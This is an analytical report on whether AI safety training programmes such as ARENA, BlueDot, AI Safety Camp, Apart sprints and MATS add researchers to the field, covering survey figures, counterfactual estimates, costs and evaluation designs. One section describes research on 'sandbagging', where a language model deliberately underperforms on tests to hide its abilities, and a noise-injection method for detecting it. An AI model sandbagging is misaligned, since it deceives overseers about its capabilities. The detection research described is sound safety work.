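These programmes publish job figures without comparing attendees with similar people who did not attend. ARENA, which has the most complete survey, questioned all 26 people who finished its course in June 2026, once before the first day and once on the last day. Their average self-rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 for reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for designing tests of AI models. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. The survey doesn't measure how much they retained, and skills can fade within a month, as they did for the microsurgery students who practised for a single day.

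Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety waiting for them, but all six had secured these before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications had come about through the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had yet been hired.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It reports on its *Technical AI Safety* page that it has trained over 10,000 people and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, and BlueDot believes that only a few thousand people in the world do such work. The 25% and the "hundreds" could both be right if many people drop out of the courses, or if "impactful roles" include a lot of work outside AI safety, but they can't both be estimates of how many people joined the field.

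BlueDot made a more careful estimate for its 2022 alignment course. By 2024, 123 participants (37%) were working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot reviewed their survey answers and the career plans they had described in 2022, and concluded that 20 of them (about 6% of the cohort) would not have been in the field without the course. BlueDot was still judging its own course, but it at least tried to estimate the counterfactual effect.

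Apart Research counted 485 sprint reports, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations by November 2025. The number of placements equals 0.6% of the number of sprint participants, or 29% of the number of fellows. Some of the totals seem out of date, because Apart gave the same numbers of papers and fellows in a funding appeal several months earlier and has published more since.

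The evidence on mentored part-time projects is mostly anecdotal. EleutherAI, which ran a summer programme of this kind, reports that some participants kept working for months afterwards and that at least four projects became workshop papers. Workshops accept shorter or less finished work than main conferences do, but for most of those involved the paper was their first publication.

AI Safety Camp credits its alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations. Its projects had also attracted $1.4 million in later grants by December 2024, according to its funding case. Three of the eleven projects on its list received 83% of that money, so the total is a poor guide to what usually happens to a camp project. The job count is not a reliable measure of the programme's success either, because it includes a job at OpenAI, and the organisers consider such jobs harmful on balance.

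### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

The most detailed outside evidence on any of these programmes is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024), though it isn't fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and Arb Research discloses that both its directors were alumni of the camp. Arb Research also says that the directors and the organisers could comment before publication, but that Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently of them.

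Holton's team began with a survey, but only 24 of the camp's 249 participants replied, about 10%. Four of them considered the camp pivotal in their move into alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all participants if the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply.

The team therefore relied more on public records. They traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which took place online, and narrowed them down in two steps:

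1. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one piece afterwards. Camp projects and work that followed from them did not count. This left 21 people.
2. They removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight people, or 7.9%, whom they judged to have plausibly changed course because of the camp.

Holton settled on a conversion rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The cost of each additional researcher then follows from

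cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. The best case is $60,000 ÷ (100 × 0.10) = $6,000, and the worst is $300,000 ÷ (100 × 0.05) = $60,000. Arb's headline range of $12,000–30,000 leaves out both extremes. For comparison, a year of training funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports many newcomers to the field, cost $53,000 on average.

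The second step is weak because research experience shows how new somebody was to research, not whether the camp changed their plans. A student with no publications who applies to an alignment camp may well publish something on AI within a few years anyway. The count would also have excluded an experienced machine-learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to alignment, and anyone who went into policy or engineering and published nothing. Counting people who would have published anyway is probably the larger error, since, as Holton acknowledges, applicants were already interested in the field. A comparison with rejected applicants would have helped to show whether the camp changed people's plans.

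The sample is also small. With eight people out of 101, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% through chance alone. The result is close to BlueDot's 6%, which is mildly reassuring, but both estimates rely on somebody's judgement of what people would otherwise have done.

The cost estimates are probably too low. Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who ran the ninth camp for 159 participants, had not been paid for it by the time it ended. A programme that depends on unpaid organisers could cost much more to run if they left. The formula also leaves out the participants' own time, which over three months may be worth more than the budget.

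Estimates of what a new researcher is worth are even less certain. In the discussion of Arb's report, Holton assumed that each one would do ten years of good work and calculated that $1 million would buy 333 research years. After another participant objected, Holton discounted later years by 20% a year, counted only half of the new researchers as scientists and arrived at about 75. Holton added that a three-year delay before they entered the field would halve this figure. The camp could still be good value at the lower figure, but such calculations are too unreliable for choosing between programmes, because two reasonable changes can reduce the result by three-quarters.

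Another objection in the same discussion was that the camps differed too much to evaluate together. One commenter recalled that the 2018 camp had accepted about 80% of applicants, because nearly all of them were serious. Holton agreed that the early, in-person camps were different and trusted the records from the three online camps more. Even those records may be a poor guide to a camp in 2026, when far more people have heard of AI alignment and can choose other programmes.

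### From a weekend to a research organisation

One sprint project shows that a lot can happen after the weekend and that it is hard to tell how much of it to credit to the sprint. In June 2024 Apart Research held a sprint on deception by AI models with Apollo Research, which studies the subject. Apart's *Finding Deception in Language Models* reports that 189 people took part and submitted 21 final entries.

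A team of five led by Cameron Tice, a recent biology graduate, worked on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. They added random noise to the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Noise makes an ordinary model worse, but a sandbagging model improved before it deteriorated, probably because the noise disrupted the sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability.

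The project first became a workshop paper, *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment*. The full version, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025), was published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All five members of the original team are among its authors, so both the project and the collaboration continued. More experienced people helped as co-authors: Clement Neo and Jacob Haimes, two of Apart's research assistants, and Fabien Roger, one of the eight AI Safety Camp alumni in Arb's final count.

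Tice meanwhile took a master's degree at Cambridge and worked as a research manager for ERA, an AI safety fellowship there. Tice and Puria Radmard, a doctoral student, won project grants of $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they founded Geodesic Research, which later asked for another $450,000 to cover six months of salaries and obtained about $500,000 in computing from the institute. By the time it became independent of its parent charity in 2026, it had seed money from a second fund and was finalizing a larger grant.

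The NeurIPS paper clearly grew out of the sprint, but Geodesic's connection to it is looser. According to Apart Research, Tice has described applying to the hackathon as life-changing. However, Geodesic studies how to make models safer in the earlier stages of training, not sandbagging, and its founders credit the ERA fellowship and a talk in Cambridge with introducing them to several of their colleagues. Tice also expressed hope at the time that the sprint would lead to a career change, which suggests that the decision to change careers came first. The sprint may have given Tice confidence and a first publication, with other people's money and a year in Cambridge providing the rest of what it took to start Geodesic.

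### Do sprint projects last longer?

In the Devpost and Major League Hacking studies, about 4–7% of ordinary hackathon projects still showed some activity five or six months later. Apart's figures give a similar percentage. If each of its 22 papers grew out of a different sprint report, 4.5% of the 485 reports led to a paper. If its 105 fellows worked in teams of four, they had about 26 projects, equal to 5% of the number of reports.

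These percentages are not comparable because the hackathon studies counted any change to a project's code, however small, while a peer-reviewed paper takes months of work. A sprint project can also continue without becoming a paper. If most of Apart's papers came from sprints, the share of its projects with any activity after six months must be higher than 4.5%, perhaps much higher. That would not mean the sprints themselves produced more durable ideas, because Apart gives selected teams staff support and computing that the students on Devpost seldom had.

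The share that continues with support also depends on how many teams Apart can afford to help. In November 2025 it was already turning away qualified people for lack of money. A single 2026 sprint across 17 cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia produced 216 submissions, according to *Running the Bogota Hub*, an organiser's account. That is almost half as many as the previous 45 sprints combined. Unless the Studio has grown just as fast, a smaller share of teams will now get help, even if their projects are as good as before.

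A fair comparison would follow all the reports from a few sprints, including those Apart did not select, and check their code after six months, as Nolte and colleagues did.

### A cheap test of fit

Defenders of sprints can reasonably reply that the main purpose was always to let people find out whether they enjoy alignment research and are any good at it before they leave a job or take up a fellowship, rather than to produce continued projects. *Running the Bogota Hub* puts the cost of adding a physical site to the 2026 sprint at $104 a participant, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes and judging that Apart provided. At that rate, the $43,200 that MATS offers one fellow in stipend and computing would let about 400 people try research for a weekend. Even if most of them discover that it doesn't suit them, the money is not wasted, because some would otherwise have taken months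 to find that out.

The Bogotá event reached beginners. Of the 33 people who came on the first day, 25 submitted a report. Thirteen answered a survey beforehand. Nine of them had at most taken a course or read about the field, and two had published work on AI safety.

It is unclear how well a sprint tests research ability. A weekend shows whether somebody can quickly turn an idea into a report with people they have just met. Research also requires patience with a problem that isn't going well, which nobody can demonstrate in 48 hours. Winning a prize at an ordinary hackathon also did not clearly predict months of further work. Apart addresses this by testing people for longer in later stages, so the sprint only has to identify those worth assessing further.

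Longer courses may be too selective to help people find out whether the field suits them. ARENA sees itself as a way to find this out, and welcomes the possibility that some participants will decide against the field. But participants' average confidence that AI safety was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and only one of the 26 finished with no plans to look for a job in it. ARENA chooses applicants partly for their likelihood of pursuing such a career, so most of the screening happens before the course starts.

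This is also the main evidence for the sceptical view that short programmes mostly recruit people who were already committed. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. In Arb's survey of AI Safety Camp, eight of the 24 respondents said the camp had nudged them but believed they were already heading for safety research. One alumnus in the discussion of that survey had left a job before the camp, took BlueDot's course during it, then attended MATS twice and became an independent researcher. All three programmes can truthfully count this person as a success, so adding their totals would overstate how many people have entered the field.

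The two views are more compatible than they seem. Somebody can be committed to a subject without knowing whether they have any talent for it, and a sprint may help them find out quickly. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a review by an outside researcher, similarly describes the camp as mainly a way for people to test their fit and show future employers what they can do. The sceptics' evidence undermines claims about recruitment much more than the claim that sprints help people decide whether to pursue a subject.

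Programmes can also help committed people start sooner. BlueDot believes that it sped up the careers of 85 members of its 2022 cohort who would have entered the field anyway. Saving each of them a year, which is probably a generous estimate, would add 85 years of work. The 20 people who would not otherwise have joined would add 200 years if they each stayed for ten. On these assumptions, the small minority whom the course recruited account for most of its effect, and a programme that recruited nobody would have to speed up many more careers to have the same effect.

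A test of fit is only useful if those who pass can continue doing research. The Bogotá organiser had 179 applicants and found money for the event, but also had a full-time job and could not support everyone who wanted to keep working afterwards. AI Safety Camp argues that the field's main shortages are now money for salaries and people to manage organisations. If so, producing more researchers will not advance the field, as Holton pointed out. The programmes' own funding is also insecure. In 2025 Apart Research warned that it would have to disband its team when its funding ran out that June, but it survived and went on to run the much larger sprints that followed.

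## Mentored fellowships in AI alignment: the case of MATS

Many people who do well in a sprint or a course then apply to a mentored fellowship, and MATS is the best documented of these. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, published by MATS, reports that 631 researchers had taken part by September 2026, less than five years after the program began. MATS staff have also published alumni surveys and fairly frank accounts of what went wrong. But most fellows now stay much longer than three months, so it is hard to say how much of the program's record is due to a short format.

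### How the fellowship works

Applicants start with a form that takes an hour or two. MATS (2026) tells them to then expect reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on which mentors they want to work with. The mentors come from AI companies, charities and government institutes, and they make the final choice. In a discussion of Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, explained that mentors are volunteers and the best of them will only work with the strongest applicants.

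*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis on a website that names no author or publisher, reports that about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened and scored their applications, roughly 600 reached the mentors, and about 120 applicants (5.5%) received offers. The analysis also reports that a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The comparison of test scores with mentor ratings covers only people who got in, most of whom had good scores, so it would understate any real link between the two. The analysis seems to use MATS's internal records, but it refers to MATS in the third person, and some of its other figures can't be right.

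A fellow and a mentor settle on a project over the first few weeks. The fellow then writes a research plan and, at the end of the twelve weeks, presents a poster at a symposium. A research manager checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects and gives advice on careers or papers. Fellows receive a stipend ($1,250 a week in September 2026), computing resources, meals and help with housing.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS decides on the basis of the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows continue. If they all stay for six months (26 weeks), the average time at MATS is

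12 + 0.75 × 26 = 31.5 weeks

The extension accounts for 19.5 of those weeks, or 62%, close to MATS's own estimate of 60%. People who extend spend 38 to 64 weeks at MATS in total. By comparison, the shortest training time Bettencourt and colleagues estimated for their six scientific fields was about 73 weeks.

Much of the finished research also comes from the extension. Fellows who extended in 2024 told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme, which then lasted ten weeks, and many said they produced work they could show to others during the extension. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, some employers said three months was often too short to show whether somebody could work independently or only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

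The first phase of MATS is therefore a short format, but for most fellows the whole programme is now closer to a first research job. Its recent results are a poor guide to what the twelve-week first phase would achieve alone. In 2026 MATS also added a third yearly cohort, in autumn, with a shorter main phase of ten weeks.

### What "80% of alumni" means

MATS published its most detailed alumni survey in 2024, covering the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It has since given three newer percentages, but the four figures are less similar than they appear.

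| Date | Alumni covered | Share | Work that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The 72 who answered, out of about 157 | 78% | AI alignment or control, including independent research |
| Autumn 2025 | Those who graduated before 2025 | 80% | AI safety or security |
| Winter 2025–26 | "Alumni" | About 80% | "Directly" in AI safety or security |
| September 2026 | "Alumni" | 75% | AI alignment, transparency and security |

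Only the first row has a response rate, which was 46%. The 78% in that row is 56 of 72 respondents, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research. Because the outcomes of non-respondents are unknown, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

In its call for applications that autumn, MATS applied the 80% in the second row only to people "who graduated before 2025". A few months later, it gave about the same percentage for alumni in general. The restriction left out a large group, since one 2025 cohort alone had 98 fellows, over a fifth of everyone MATS had taught by then. Including recent graduates could lower the percentage, because they have had less time to find work, or raise it, because those still in the extension might count as working in the field.

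The fall to 75% is just as hard to interpret. Jobs may have become scarcer, MATS may now include more recent graduates, or it may have recounted. The kinds of work it counts have also changed since 2024. MATS doesn't explain in any of the three later statements how it traced its alumni, so readers can't tell whether the record has improved or worsened.

### Five months after the extension

MATS's most informative follow-up is much smaller and covers its four-month extension in 2024, which accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and another four were doing some related work. Six were independent researchers, four were studying for doctorates, one had co-founded an organisation called Decode Research, and three had no paid work.

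It is unclear how many had found jobs at established organisations. In its summary, MATS reports 6% at technical safety organisations, which would be one person, but it later reports about 17% at established organisations, which would be three. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding, although one person had joined such a company in a technical role unrelated to safety.

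Eighteen people are too few for precise percentages, and five months is a short time to change careers. Still, these fellows had passed two rounds of selection and done about six months of supervised research. If one in six of them had no paid work, a talented newcomer who had done only a weekend sprint would presumably have more trouble finding it.

A 2025 survey may be sound, but the unsigned website's account of it is too unreliable to use. The page reports 123 replies and analyses 106. Its table implies that 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. The page describes these as current employers, so most respondents would need to have two. The text beneath the table gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+". It also ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills among the benefits of MATS, although increased skill has the most votes in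 the accompanying table.

Figures for other fellowships are no easier to check. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time, reports that 90% of its alumni are in the field, but Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates about 80% across nine fellowships. It also found that over 10% of alumni went on to another fellowship, which kept them in the field as trainees but did not mean they had found a job.

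### What counts as alignment work

In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS lists three such alumni because two others answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities, and one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining". The third was supporting start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work.

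People disagree about whether such jobs are a success or a failure because they disagree about AI companies, as with the OpenAI job that AI Safety Camp counts. Kidd says people in the field disagree even about whether training models on human feedback, one of its best-known techniques, has been good for safety. A survey can't settle that disagreement, but MATS could report employers and roles separately so that readers can decide which to count.

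Independent research is certainly alignment work, but nobody has created a post for the person who does it, and many independent researchers live on short grants. One respondent had been applying for suitable jobs for years and found further work on short-term grants too stressful. The 49% in jobs and internships is therefore a better measure than the 78% of whether the field can keep its people, though it still includes internships, which are temporary.

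### New organisations

Alumni can also create jobs for others. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, over 30 in all. The best known is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch one another's research and become friends before anyone had to commit.

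This is a convincing account of how a fellowship could help start an organisation in a way that a weekend event could not easily imitate. But Hobbhahn had already done independent alignment research before MATS and might have founded something else. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, was more cautious. Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's research programme would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. The founders of Cadenza Labs said that probably no version of their organisation would have existed without MATS, and those of PRISM Eval said "possibly".

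The number of posts shows scale better than the number of organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated the full-time staff of AI safety organisations. Apollo had 19, Timaeus eight, Cadenza three, and Simplex and Decode Research, which alumni also founded, two each. These 34 posts are about 5% of the 620 technical posts in the analysis. That would be a respectable contribution from one fellowship, but Apollo accounts for more than half of it.

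Some alumni have also gone on to mentor others. Hobbhahn became a MATS mentor, and Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups at MATS and SPAR. It would be useful if MATS reported the share of alumni who become mentors.

### What alumni think MATS changed

Most respondents to the 2024 survey believed that MATS had helped them. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator there, and 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills in ways that helped them with job applications. Eighty-two per cent called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, compared with 72% for mentorship.

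MATS reports that 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This must be a percentage of those who had published, because only 68% of respondents had. Thomas-Walters rightly objects to combining the two answers, since "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 8% said that MATS had made their publication much better.

Alumni may overestimate how much MATS changed their careers, because people who enjoyed a programme and got a job afterwards tend to connect the two. They may also underestimate it, because they can't know which introductions they would have missed elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a similar survey of several hundred people in the field, in which over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the main influences on their path. But a project can influence someone's path without being necessary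 to it, so this survey doesn't establish what would have happened without those projects either.

Thomas-Walters finds it most revealing that 30% of MATS respondents said they would have come without a stipend. She argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS's results may reflect selection more than training. Her audit found that none of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who did not attend.

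People might also be willing to work unpaid because MATS offers a mentor who would otherwise never answer their emails. Kidd describes the alternative to MATS in roughly this way, with juniors moving to a research hub on a grant and hoping for a reply. The 30% is good evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show what these people would have managed on their own. It also suggests that MATS could have paid some of them less, and MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after earlier feedback from alumni.

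Kidd's main defence is that MATS aims to bring strong people into the field sooner and does not need to be the only reason they enter it. Fellows with better offers would presumably take them, which is a reasonable argument that MATS is the best option open to many of them, but it doesn't show how much time MATS saves them. The survey gives a little evidence on that, with 10% saying MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months. The published results include no equivalent question about first jobs, which would be a better test of Kidd's claim.

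### Posts, mentors and grants

Thomas-Walters found no evidence from any of the 17 programmes on whether their alumni take jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled. This depends largely on how many jobs are unfilled.

McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, so the field had grown by about 40% a year. If it kept up that rate, it would add 440 posts in a year. Suppose that another 10% of the 1,100 leave and employers replace them all. The number of openings is then

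440 + 110 = 550

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete a fellowship in 2026, about four for every opening. Competition for research jobs may be even worse, because McAleese fitted technical posts separately and found growth of only 21% a year.

This comparison is rough. As one university researcher objected, McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations and missed many who do such work elsewhere. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, which inflates the total. Even if the field were twice as large and grew at the same rate, there would still be about two fellows for every opening. Some fellows do several programmes or return to a degree, which reduces the competition, but experienced people from outside also apply for the jobs.

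Universities may take in more people than these figures suggest. Four of the 18 extension fellows were in doctoral programmes, and MATS noted that academic plans seemed easier to carry out than plans to join a frontier lab. Alignment could then become more like complexity science, with computer science departments paying for much of the work. The field would then depend less on alignment charities, provided that those departments also gave permanent posts to people who study alignment.

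Money alone would not remove the shortage of supervisors that Teichman's interviewees described. Because the interviewees hire people who need very little supervision, junior people have fewer places to become senior. Kidd likewise finds strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. Admitting more fellows would not solve this, and could make it worse by using up the mentors' time.

Other obstacles have little to do with fellows' ability. Some large organisations had work for more people but no permission to hire them. Frontier labs usually choose their own engineers for jobs building safety research into products. These engineers already know the company's systems, while people outside the company have no way to practise the work.

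Fellowships also depend on a small number of donors. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records two grants totalling $3.38 million for the programme, and in 2024 MATS wrote that it could not run future programmes without its donors. In that year's extension, fellows had to find their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. The same donors paid for much of the training and some of the independent research that followed, so losing one large donor would hurt both.

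Fellowships can still be useful even if they don't enlarge the field. They save employers effort in finding good candidates, and a better researcher in the same post may be worth a great deal. Employers could help establish whether these benefits matter more than growth by publishing how long their vacancies stay open, how many people apply and why searches fail. If many good candidates apply and searches for junior staff rarely fail, another fellowship place adds little to the size of the field.

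### If AI does more of the research

AI has started to change which people employers want. Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody else has to rewrite it. Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer people to carry out experiments that others have designed, and more who can choose good problems, judge results and direct AI systems.

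This is awkward for fellowships that take in beginners. Interviewees also considered research judgement the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. The forecasts may be wrong. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, though he thought its broad categories of researcher still made sense.

One commenter in a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* drew a stronger conclusion. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of training. A person who starts at MATS in January 2027 and extends for six months finishes in late September. If AI takes over alignment research at the end of 2028, they will have 15 months to work in the field, an eighth of the ten years that Holton assumed when valuing AI Safety Camp.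 The research done during the fellowship is additional, but the training would still be worth far less than under Holton's assumption.

Asya Bergal, who wrote the piece and works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She therefore thinks most such training remains worthwhile even if very little time is left. The main exception is programmes for school pupils. Another reply was that most of the good done by people in AI safety doesn't come from their research, and that newcomers can use AI models to make up for missing experience.

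That last point conflicts with what Teichman heard from employers, at least for engineering. Bergal's reply is more persuasive, but it supports some kinds of training much more than others. On a 2028 timeline, a fellowship that gets an experienced engineer into a job within months could still help, while a course that leads to a doctorate would mostly come too late. If AI takes another fifteen years to reach that level, the doctorate looks much better, and the field will also need the supervisors it is now failing to train.

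MATS has long argued for moving quickly. In 2023 it responded to criticism that it was training too many people partly by arguing that shorter timelines made its goals more important. It has since added a track for founders and people who run programmes, starting in autumn 2026, and now says the main shortage in AI safety is increasingly one of organisation. If that is right, the new track could do more to help the field absorb trained people than the same number of extra research places, because a successful founder creates jobs for fellows from other programmes as well as from MATS.

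## How to measure whether a programme builds the field

An evaluator can use an alumni survey such as MATS's to estimate how many researchers a programme adds to the field, but needs two more figures. It is fairly easy to find out how many of the people who did not reply are in the field. Estimating how many alumni would have entered the field anyway requires a comparison group.

### From survey replies to additional researchers

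In MATS's 2024 survey, 56 of about 157 alumni said they worked in the field and 85 did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 ÷ 157) to 90% (141 ÷ 157). The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who did not reply, here 54 percentage points. Tracing some of the missing alumni narrows it, but teaching more people doesn't. Suppose an evaluator picks 40 of the 85 at random, looks them up online and finds 20 of them in the field. The best estimate is then that half of the 85 work in the field, which puts the share for all alumni at 63%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 69%. Looking up 40 people takes a few days. The sample has to be random, because an evaluator who looks up the names that staff remember will mostly find successes. Arb Research took a similar approach when it traced AI Safety Camp's participants through public records.

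The next step is to subtract the people who would have entered the field without the programme:

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant ÷ (share in the field − share who would be there anyway)

Nobody knows what share of MATS fellows would have become researchers in the field without the programme. If it is 60%, a 78% outcome means 18 additional researchers per 100 fellows. The table uses the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers each fellow for 2027, and leaves out staff, housing and mentors' time. It shows the result for the 78% that respondents reported and for the 63% in the invented tracing exercise.

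| Would have entered anyway (assumed) | Added per 100 if 78% are in the field | Cost of each | Added per 100 if 63% are in the field | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | $114,000 | 23 | $188,000 |
| 60% | 18 | $240,000 | 3 | $1,440,000 |
| 70% | 8 | $540,000 | −7 | – |

The estimates become very unstable when the two shares are close, as they probably are for a programme that admits people who were likely to succeed anyway. The most selective fellowships therefore need the most careful measurement.

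The −7 in the last row would mean that the programme drove people away, which is unlikely on average but can happen to individuals. More programmes should ask alumni whether the programme harmed any of their outcomes, as MATS did. One MATS alumnus replied that the experience had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement.

A head count also misses the benefit of helping people start research sooner than they otherwise would, which MATS says is its main aim. Evaluators should therefore record when each person starts their first research job. If 100 fellows start eight months sooner than similar people who did not attend, they gain about 67 years of work between them, even if a head count five years later shows no difference between the groups.

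### Three ways to find a comparison group

The cheapest comparison is with rejected applicants, whose names and applications the programme already has. One reader of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* suggested paying each of them $50 to complete a survey. Surveying 400 people would cost $20,000, less than half of what MATS offers one fellow. This method tends to overstate the programme's effect, even after adjusting for what the applications recorded, because the programme selects the applicants it thinks are most promising. It is still worth doing, because if fellows barely outperform rejected applicants despite this bias, that suggests the programme has little effect.

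Rejected applicants also join other fellowships. Of the 647 fellowship alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. A study comparing MATS alumni with rejected applicants would therefore partly compare MATS with other fellowships. That comparison is useful to a donor choosing between MATS and another fellowship, but it would understate what fellowships as a whole contribute.

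A regression discontinuity, or cut-off design, deals with selection better. It uses the admission score itself:

outcome = a + b × (score − cut-off) + τ × admitted

Here a is the expected outcome for someone at the cut-off who is not admitted, and b accounts for the tendency of people with higher scores to do better anyway. "Admitted" is 1 for those who got in and 0 for the rest, so τ is the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, which is the estimated effect of admission. The design assumes that people just above and just below the cut-off are alike, and that nobody changes a score to get a favoured applicant in.

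Scores do seem noisy enough for that. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later revised the ratings. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". *MATS fellow selection* similarly concludes that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, although its figures for three cohorts range from 8% to 34%.

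The design would be awkward to apply to MATS. In summer 2026, roughly the top 600 applicants by score reached the mentors, but mentors hardly ever ranked anyone from the bottom of that group, so applicants just above the cut-off were almost no more likely to get in than those just below it. The useful cut-off is between the last person to whom each mentor made an offer and the first on the waiting list, and an evaluator would have to combine many such lists. Summer 2026 was also the first round with central scoring. Thomas-Walters suggests checking applicants' careers 18 months after the decision, which for that round will not be until late 2027.

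The ethical problems are small because nobody loses a place. But applicants supplied their data for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends adding a consent box to future application forms and, for past applicants, either asking for consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using their data.

The result applies only to applicants near the admission cutoff. MATS could use it to decide whether to admit 130 fellows instead of 120, but not to estimate the programme's effect on its strongest fellows. That effect could be larger, because those fellows may produce most of the valuable research, or smaller, because they are the most likely to have succeeded without MATS.

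A lottery needs the fewest assumptions, mainly that organisers respect the draw and trace both groups equally well. The professional body behind CeMENT ran one for a decade. The odds need not be even, and Ginther and colleagues describe groups of eight in which, for example, five people won and three lost. Organisers have also randomised access to much bigger opportunities than a fellowship. Malengo, a charity that helps Ugandan students study in Germany, has a randomised trial of its programme. In September 2025, 89% of its students answered its regular survey, though people who still depend on a charity have more reason to reply than alumni do.

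Kidd doubts that a lottery at MATS would be worth it. Kidd argues that every cohort matters because AI may match human abilities in only a few years, and that slightly weaker fellows could do real harm if they took up the best mentors' time. Another participant in that discussion thought it unfair that the best applicant might lose a draw.

Both objections are much weaker against a lottery for only the last places, though they are good reasons not to draw lots for every place. Each mentor could admit the clear favourites, then name two people they would be equally happy to take for one remaining place, and MATS could toss a coin. A mentor with no preference between the two would lose nothing. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort, so if 60 agreed, each cohort would produce 60 people admitted by chance and 60 turned away by chance, with little extra work beyond tracing them. Like the cut-off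 design, this would measure the effect only on people near the margin.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 45% of comparable people would enter the field without a programme and 60% would with it. For an 80% chance of finding that difference significant at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170 people

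The 7.84 is the square of 2.8, the multiplier in the earlier formula for minimum detectable effects. With 60 pairs per cohort, MATS would have enough people after three cohorts, or about a year at its current pace. With a single cohort, it could reliably detect only effects of about 25 percentage points or more.

| Study | Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 45% to 60% | 170 |
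| Lottery in which 17% of losers attend later | 45% to 60% | 247 |
| Cut-off design | 45% to 60% | about 680 |
| Lottery | 45% to 55% | 388 |
| Lottery | 31% to 37% | 973 |

The second row uses the share of CeMENT's lottery losers who eventually attended. Their attendance shrinks the gap between winners and losers, so the study needs more people to detect it. The cut-off design needs about four times as many people as a lottery if scores are evenly spread around the cut-off, because having a high score and being admitted go together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

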